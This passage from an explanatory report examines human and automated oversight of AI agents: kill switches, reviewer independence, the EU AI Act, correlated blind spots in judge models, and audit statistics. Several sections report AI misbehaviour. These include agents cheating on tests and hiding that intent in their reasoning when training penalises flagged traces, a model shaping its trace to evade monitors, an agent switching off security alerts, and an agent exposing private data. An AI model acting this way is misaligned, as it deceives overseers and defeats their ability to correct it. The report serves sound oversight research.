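OpenAI announced a tool for such stops on 9 November 2026. A central service called Control Room gives each research job an identifier, and the software that runs the models checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. A stop order cancels the job's authorisation, so the job gets no more output from any model. Raj reports that this happens within 35 seconds of the order. The delay comes from caching, the storage of recent answers to cope with the number of requests. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that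 a researcher or a monitoring system can give the order.

Control Room should greatly shorten the last part of a response as slow as July's, but the 35 seconds begin only after a person or system has decided to stop the job. Stopping a model's output also doesn't undo what the model has started, and CIOL points out that the underlying process may keep running. For example, if the agent has already launched a program that copies files to another server, the copying could continue. A reviewer therefore also needs the power to cancel credentials and cut network connections, or immediate access to someone who has it.

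The reviewer also needs to be able to reach someone who knows the system. An on-call engineer for each important system would help reviewers avoid a mistake like the one at Knight Capital, where staff removed software that was working properly. The engineer can also say whether it is safe to pause the agent partway through its task.

But the engineer shouldn't have the final say. OpenAI's test run continued in June after on-call staff advised that it didn't need to stop. When a run stops, the team that owns it loses time and may miss a deadline, while a reviewer who reports to someone else loses nothing. The website LLMBase reports that OpenAI's Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response teams investigate its alerts. Their names suggest that they are somewhat separate from the researchers whose work they might stop, but don't show who controls the reviewers' pay or promotion.

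A simple way to protect this independence is to let one reviewer pause a session but require the reviewer's team to agree before it restarts. If the owners object, they can appeal to somebody senior to both sides. At OpenAI, two existing bodies could hear the largest disputes. According to the company, its decisions about whether protections are sufficient may go to an internal Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees those decisions. Neither body is likely to rule on an alert overnight, so the session should stay paused until they can. The case for independence rests on reasoning about conflicts of interest, not on a trial comparing independent reviewers with others.

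Reviewers will sometimes stop harmless work. If a company punishes them for it, they will become reluctant to stop anything, so it should judge them by their overall results on planted and reread cases. According to CIOL, OpenAI hasn't published how often anyone uses Control Room or how many false alerts have led to stops. Outsiders therefore can't yet tell how much harmless work is disrupted in practice.

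A company also has to decide in advance what happens when nobody answers an alert. Control Room denies every request if the service itself fails, a design engineers call "fail-closed", and a company can treat a missing reviewer the same way. For a severe alert, the software could call the first person on duty, call a second after five minutes and pause the session after ten. OpenAI's rule allows staff 30 minutes to clear such an alert, but a payment or a deletion may need an immediate block. If nobody answers a minor alert, the work can continue while the case waits. The exact times are a matter of judgement, but the company should test them by paging people with planted alerts at night.

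### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 will require organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

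The high-risk category covers uses such as hiring and assessing people's creditworthiness, so it would normally include an agent that scores a bank's loan applicants but not one that fixes software tests. The duties were to begin in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

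Article 14 names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness is a modest goal, since even long experience didn't protect the radiologists from wrong suggestions. The Article doesn't require anyone to hide the system's output at first, plant test cases or limit how long reviewers work at a queue. It comes closer to prescribing a procedure for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera. In most cases, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which is much like using a second independent reader.

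A company could perhaps satisfy most of the list in Article 14 with a trained person, a warning about bias and a stop button, even if that person catches nothing. The word "effectively" leaves room for a stricter reading. If planted alerts showed that reviewers missed most violations, the company would struggle to argue that they were overseeing the system effectively. But Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, so regulators and courts will have to decide how much this matters.

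### Ben Green's objection

Rules of this kind may do harm if people can't do what the rules assume. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. They include the European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, Canada's requirement that a person make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI, and a Washington State law that allows some uses of facial recognition if important decisions receive "meaningful human review".

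Green argues that most research finds people cannot perform the oversight that policies require of them. Requiring a person to check each decision can therefore make a faulty or unjust algorithm look acceptable enough for an agency to adopt, without fixing it. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved the result.

The same thing could easily happen with agents. A company that says "people review every serious alert" may feel free to give an agent access to production systems when it otherwise wouldn't. If the agent then deletes a customer's records, the company can blame the reviewer who closed the alert, even if that person had a hundred other alerts waiting.

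One reply is that Green wrote about a different task. He defines human oversight as a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision, such as when a judge chooses whether to follow a risk score. In alert review, the monitor has already selected suspicious cases. The reviewer can often look up a fact that settles a case, such as what a key opens, whereas a judge can't look up whether a defendant will commit another crime. Alert reviewers are therefore more likely to succeed, but they can still defer to the monitor too readily.

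A better reply draws on Green's remedy, which still includes human oversight. He wants agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after approval. Planted alerts and re-review produce this kind of evidence about the particular people, monitor and queue that the company relies on. Recording how long each alert waited and how many others were open also makes it harder to blame one reviewer for a decision that management caused by understaffing.

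Measurement answers the objection only if the company is willing to act on the result. If reviewers catch 60% of planted violations, the company should ask whether it would give the agent the same access knowing that reviewers will miss 40% of the violations sent to them. If it wouldn't, it should reduce the access, because leaving it unchanged and keeping the reviewers as reassurance would be what Green criticises.

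Green's demand for outside approval is harder to meet. A company that plants its own alerts, marks the reviewers' answers and keeps the results private asks customers to trust it, much as the agencies he studied asked to be trusted. Publishing the catch rates, or letting an outside body plant the alerts, would partly meet his demand.

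## What automated detection can miss or damage

Planted alerts and re-review measure how well people handle the alerts they receive. Some problems with automated detection never appear in the reviewers' queue, because they involve sessions the monitor did not flag or skills that people no longer practise.

### Shared blind spots

Suppose the agent in the credentials case reads the project's instructions too broadly and concludes that it may use any key in the file. A monitor built on the same model may well interpret them the same way and raise no alert.

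Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether AI judges are lenient towards models that resemble them. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are usually right, so the researchers needed a measure that allows for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than that, and higher scores mean they share more mistakes.

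Nine AI models judged written answers from 39 models to 8,707 exam-style questions, without an answer key. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models more similar to itself, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller sibling, Qwen2.5-7B, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the sibling scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the same questions (41% versus 51%).

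Accuracy explains part of that correlation, because accurate models deserve high scores and also tend to resemble accurate judges. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

In a comparison of 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, the more capable models made more similar mistakes. A company that monitors an AI agent with a model from a different developer may therefore get less independence than it expects.

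The judges in this study are several generations old, and they marked exam answers rather than reading agent logs. The study also doesn't prove that similarity causes leniency. Proving that would require making a judge less similar without making it less capable, which Goel and colleagues call an open problem.

Similarity matters most when a company relies on one monitor to catch what another misses. Suppose each of two monitors misses 20 of the invented company's 100 bad sessions a day. If their mistakes are unrelated, only about 4 sessions escape both. With yes-or-no verdicts, the monitors would agree on 68 of the 100 sessions by chance, so a similarity score of 0.5 means they agree on 84, and 12 escape both. The company would do better to pair its monitor with an unrelated one that misses 30, since only about 6 would escape both.

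Using a different model is therefore a good way to address the problem, even if that model is somewhat weaker. But an unrelated model may be hard to find. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found that switching to a different architecture may not be enough to make the mistakes differ.

It is better to use evidence that doesn't depend on how a model interprets the instructions, such as network logs. But shared errors remain a problem for questions that can't be answered from logs, such as whether the user's request covered an action.

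A passing test is weak evidence about an agent if a closely related agent wrote the test. Help Net Security reports on an analysis by researchers from the University of Oxford and SaferAI, who applied safety methods from aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants to AI developers. They warn that when agents write much of a company's code and tests, the tests miss the same problems the agents miss. Reviewers also start to base their sense of what is normal on agent-written code.

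### Reasoning that is harder to read

A second monitor helps little if the evidence both monitors read becomes less informative. This seems to have happened with GPT-6 Astra. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI reported in its September 2026 model card that monitors are substantially worse at detecting misbehaviour from Astra's reasoning trace than from those of earlier models. Astra often writes shorter traces that omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs, and it leaves the trace nearly empty more often than its predecessors did. OpenAI also found that Astra can shape its trace to reduce detection if it has information about the monitoring or instructions to avoid it.

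The UK AI Security Institute also tested Astra and similarly concluded that the model can solve significantly harder problems without showing its reasoning, and that the reasoning it does write is more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, cautioned that it was too early to say whether future models would follow the same pattern. A model may also produce a short trace because it doesn't need to write out steps that an earlier model did, rather than because it is hiding something.

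The effect on a monitor is much the same either way. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of bad sessions with revealing traces and 50% of those without. If 90 of the invented company's 100 daily bad sessions have revealing traces, the monitor catches 86 of the 100. If a new model leaves revealing traces in only 60, the monitor catches 74.

The company could mistake this for good news, because correct alerts would fall from 86 a day to 74, just as they would if the agents had started to behave better. Testing the monitor on recorded sessions from the old model wouldn't expose the problem either, since those traces reveal as much as they did before. To find it, the company needs to plant bad sessions from the new model.

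Less informative traces affect other parts of oversight as well as alerts. The UK AI Security Institute counts auditing models before deployment and investigating incidents as parts of oversight, along with monitoring during use. An investigator trying to work out why an agent opened a file has the same short trace the monitor had.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, which predates Astra, describes some ways to make agents easier to monitor. In its experiments, misbehaviour was easier to detect when the agent was asked follow-up questions and the monitor could read the reasoning behind its answers. A developer can also replace a model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at greater length. The smaller model can match the larger one's ability and give a monitor more to read, but it uses more computing power in total. A company that made this change would give up some of the efficiency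 it chose the larger model for, while its competitors might not.

When asked follow-up questions, an agent may give a plausible reason that played no part in what it did. The technique also may not work as well on Astra as on the models in the experiments.

Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that monitoring the reasoning trace is a core part of the company's safety strategy and currently has no good substitute. OpenAI says it won't let its models become harder to monitor beyond a further limit unless it finds new ways to show that they stay aligned in unfamiliar situations. The protection this offers depends on where the company sets the limit. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparedness work on AI systems that improve themselves, wants developers to agree on shared bounds, so that none gains an advantage by releasing a model that is harder to monitor.

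### Training against the monitor

A developer can make the problem worse by using the monitor's verdicts in training. Reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely to recur, so a developer might subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the monitor finds evidence of cheating in the trace. But a model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it in the trace, and the reward doesn't distinguish between the two.

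Suppose an agent earns 1 point for passing a test and loses 1 point if the monitor flags it. The rates in this table are invented.

| Behaviour | Passes the test | Flagged | Average reward, no penalty | Average reward, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 50% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 90% | 95% | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 90% | 20% | 0.90 | 0.70 |

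Without the penalty, training favours cheating equally whether or not the agent writes about it. The monitor flags nearly all the cheating that the agent writes about, so the developer soon learns that the test is faulty. With the penalty, training favours cheating that the agent doesn't write about. The monitor flags only a fifth of these cases, so it is much less useful, and the agent still cheats.

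A penalty of more than 2 points would make honest work the best choice in this example. But if the agent found a method that the monitor flagged only 2% of the time, the penalty would have to exceed 20 points. If the monitor also wrongly flagged 1% of honest attempts, the penalty would have to exceed 40 points, and honest work would then earn very little. A penalty works well only if the monitor is already good at catching the behaviour the agent would switch to.

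This concern has experimental support. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour and made models hide their intent.

The simplest remedy is to keep the monitor's verdict out of the reward. A flagged attempt keeps whatever reward the task gave it, and the developer uses the flag to find and repair the faulty test. The drawback is that the model keeps being rewarded for cheating until someone repairs the test. This is still usually better than including the verdict in the reward, because the developer can see the problem and knows what to fix.

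Even this doesn't remove all the pressure. A developer that uses flags to decide whether to continue a run, as OpenAI does, could keep changing its runs until the flags disappear, and end up with a model whose misbehavior the monitor misses. Choosing among a handful of runs creates far less pressure than millions of automatic adjustments, but the developer should still keep a separate monitor for the final check and never use its results to make those choices.

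Some researchers may have good reasons to train reasoning traces anyway. In process supervision, a developer rewards good steps as well as good answers, which may require training the trace. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, accepts that future research may show this to be the right approach even if it makes traces harder to monitor. If process supervision made models behave better, a company could reasonably accept some loss of visibility. But it is hard to prove that behaviour has improved when the evidence used to check it has become less reliable.

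Astra's case suggests that leaving the reward alone may not be enough. OpenAI is confident that changes to the model's architecture didn't cause the decline. The decline accompanied an increase in the model's ability to do tasks without writing out the steps. If ordinary gains in ability make traces less informative, readable reasoning will decline unless developers work to preserve it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* therefore recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect the readability of a model's reasoning.

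### What a clean audit proves

To check whether a monitor that raises few alerts is missing bad sessions, a company can have people read a random sample of the sessions it didn't flag. Finding nothing bad is reassuring, but it is only strong evidence if the sample is very large.

Let p be the share of unflagged sessions that are bad and n the number that people audit. The chance that none of the audited sessions is bad is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of a clean result satisfies

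(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the 95% upper bound. If 3,000 audits find nothing, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000.

| Audits, none bad | Missed sessions still possible in a million | Reading time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 500 hours |
| 30,000 | 100 | 5,000 hours |
| 300,000 | 10 | 50,000 hours |

The hypothetical company has only 100 bad sessions a day. After 500 hours of reading sessions without finding a bad one, it couldn't rule out that its monitor misses all 100. It would need about 30,000 audits that found nothing just to lower its upper bound on missed sessions to 100 a day.

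The bounds in the table also depend on auditors recognising every bad session they read. If they recognise 70%, the bound after 30,000 clean audits is about 143 in a million, and they need nearly 43,000 clean audits to bring it back to 100 in a million. Almost all unflagged sessions are harmless, and people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. If auditors can't recognise some kind of misbehaviour, no number of audits can put an upper bound on how often it happens.

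A company can get much more from the same effort by auditing the sessions that could do the most harm. Suppose 20,000 of the invented company's daily sessions can reach production systems. If people audit 3,000 unflagged sessions from that group and find nothing, the bound is still about 1 in 1,000, but that now means at most about 20 missed sessions a day. The company would learn almost nothing about the other 980,000 sessions, where a miss should matter less.

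AI can also do the auditing, as it does for a random 5% sample of the activity that OpenAI's probes pass. In the invented company, a day's sample of 47,500 sessions with no confirmed finds would give a bound of about 63 in a million with hardly any human reading. The figure holds only if the AI reviewer recognises what the probes miss. If it misses the same things, the larger sample only makes the company more confident in a wrong answer. People should therefore read a smaller sample without knowing what the AI concluded.

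Audits also go out of date. A team that reads 100 sessions a day needs 300 days to reach 30,000, and by then the company has probably replaced the agent. Help Net Security notes that a new model behaves differently as soon as it goes live, while the monitor keeps applying the old model's rules until somebody updates them. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers found that companies may trim monitoring rules that have never flagged a real problem. That can be sensible, but a rule against a rare disaster may never have fired because the disaster hasn't happened yet.

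To make models easier to compare, OpenAI has them continue the same recorded conversations while another AI model simulates the replies from their tools. This shows how a new model would behave in situations that real users created, but OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in the simulated replies can reveal that the setting is artificial. In a recent study, it found that models prone to reasoning about how they are being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Test results can therefore be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

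A lack of alerts can mean that alerting has been switched off. OpenAI has disclosed a case in which an agent misunderstood a user's instruction about messages and switched off security alerts. A company can guard against this by sending a harmless test alert through the whole system every hour and calling someone if it doesn't arrive.

None of these audits measures how well a monitor performs against someone looking for its gaps. Outside testers found weaknesses in an earlier version of one of OpenAI's monitors, and a random sample of ordinary work would probably not have revealed them.

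### Loss of skill

People who read logs only after an AI investigator has summarised them may become worse at reading logs themselves. The evidence for this kind of skill loss comes mainly from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark suspicious growths on the screen. After introducing the software, the centres used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

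The fall is large and unlikely to be due to chance. But nobody randomly assigned doctors to use AI or go without it, so something else may have changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a decline, but the new patients could have differed in unrecorded ways.

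Two other results in the study make it less certain that doctors simply lost skill. The number found per colonoscopy hardly changed for advanced adenomas, which matter more for cancer. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, down from the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier. If AI helped at all, this suggests that patients or working conditions had also changed, although the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

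*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of this loss of skill. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

More recently, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such loss in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

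| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For experienced doctors, the change from before to after could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher. A modest loss of skill is still possible, but a loss as large as the one in Poland, where the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower, looks unlikely.

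The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they were tested, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors work without AI for a while. This is less reassuring for a company whose monitor fails suddenly, because its reviewers would have to work unaided at once, like the Polish doctors, with no time to recover their old habits.

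The results for inexperienced doctors may matter even more, since few people have much experience reading agent logs. These doctors did better while the AI was on, but the researchers found no clear lasting gain after adjusting for differences between patients. Some did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, so the study could have missed a small benefit. Still, a company shouldn't assume that new reviewers will learn the job just by working alongside a good monitor.

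If a monitor reliably does a task better than people, their loss of skill at it matters mainly when the monitor fails or encounters something new. Companies keep people in the process for those cases, so they should give reviewers some unaided practice. Reviewers can get it by auditing unflagged sessions, as long as they work from the raw log with the AI summary switched off. Planting test cases among those sessions would show whether their skills are declining. Nobody has established how much practice is enough, so a few hours a week would be a guess.

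### Other people's work in the logs

A monitor that examines everything an agent does also examines the people who use the agent. The log may contain a customer's medical question, an employee's unfinished work or a manager's complaint about a colleague. In the credentials case, printing the file may copy the password into the log, where anyone who can read the monitor's records can find it.

False alarms increase this intrusion. To review every alert from the invented company's single monitor, reviewers would have to open 9,999 harmless sessions a day, compared with 50 after three layers. Better precision therefore protects privacy as well as saving time. The random audits that test the monitor reduce privacy, because reviewers would read up to 30,000 sessions in which people did nothing wrong.

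A company can reduce the harm by removing names and passwords before anyone reads a log, and by deleting logs when it no longer needs them. OpenAI removes identifying details from the conversations it uses to compare models. But removing details can leave reviewers without the information they need to resolve an alert, such as whether the person who asked for a file was entitled to see it. A sensible compromise is to let reviewers see the details only after they have recorded why they need them.

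Employees have another reason to worry, because a log of everything their agents did also shows in detail how they work. If managers use the logs to judge performance, staff may move their work to tools that nobody monitors, and the company would then know less about its agents than before. The company should forbid using the logs to judge performance and deny managers access to them.

The best reply to the privacy objection is that unmonitored agents can expose private data too. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. Monitoring is easier to justify for an agent that can reach thousands of people's records than for one that helps one person draft letters.

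### Who answers for a missed alert

When a developer runs its own agents, it holds the logs, operates the monitor and employs the people who respond. Even then, responsibility can be unclear. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers looked at public documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that several duties had no named owner, including the power to pause or restrict a model, according to Help Net Security. One named role could approve a model's temporary use before an audit finished, but the documents named nobody to withdraw that approval. Somebody inside each company may hold these duties, but outsiders can't tell who is responsible if nobody acts.

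Responsibility is harder to assign when a customer runs the agent. The expanded monitoring that alerts OpenAI's staff covers the company's own frontier training, evaluations and coding. Any risky command that Codex auto-review refers to a person goes to the user. A customer shouldn't assume that anyone at OpenAI will read alerts about the customer's agents, and should appoint its own reviewer.

That reviewer may have less evidence than the developer. The Stack reports that when the UK AI Security Institute tested Astra through the customer interface, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattack tasks. The developer has the model's reasoning and activations, which the customer lacks, but it lacks the customer's knowledge of what the agent is supposed to do. Privacy gives both a good reason not to share everything.

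*Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026) summarises a finding by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that model developers, the businesses that use their models and application makers often hold different information, which can obscure who is accountable. The institute also found no validated methods or agreed measures for monitoring AI systems in use. If a bank's agent leaks a customer's records, the bank can blame the software vendor for a poor monitor, and the vendor can blame the model's developer for withholding evidence. Without an agreed standard, it is hard to show that any of them fell short.

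The EU's AI Act divides some of this responsibility by law. Organisations that use high-risk systems must oversee them, and providers must collect and analyse data on how those systems perform after release. The customer and developer can settle the rest in a contract, which should state who receives each kind of alert, who can stop the agent at night, and how quickly the developer must hand over its records after an incident. Alerts should go to whoever can stop the agent, because they are of little use to anyone else. For most business agents that will be the customer, so the customer should find out before signing which evidence its monitor will receive.
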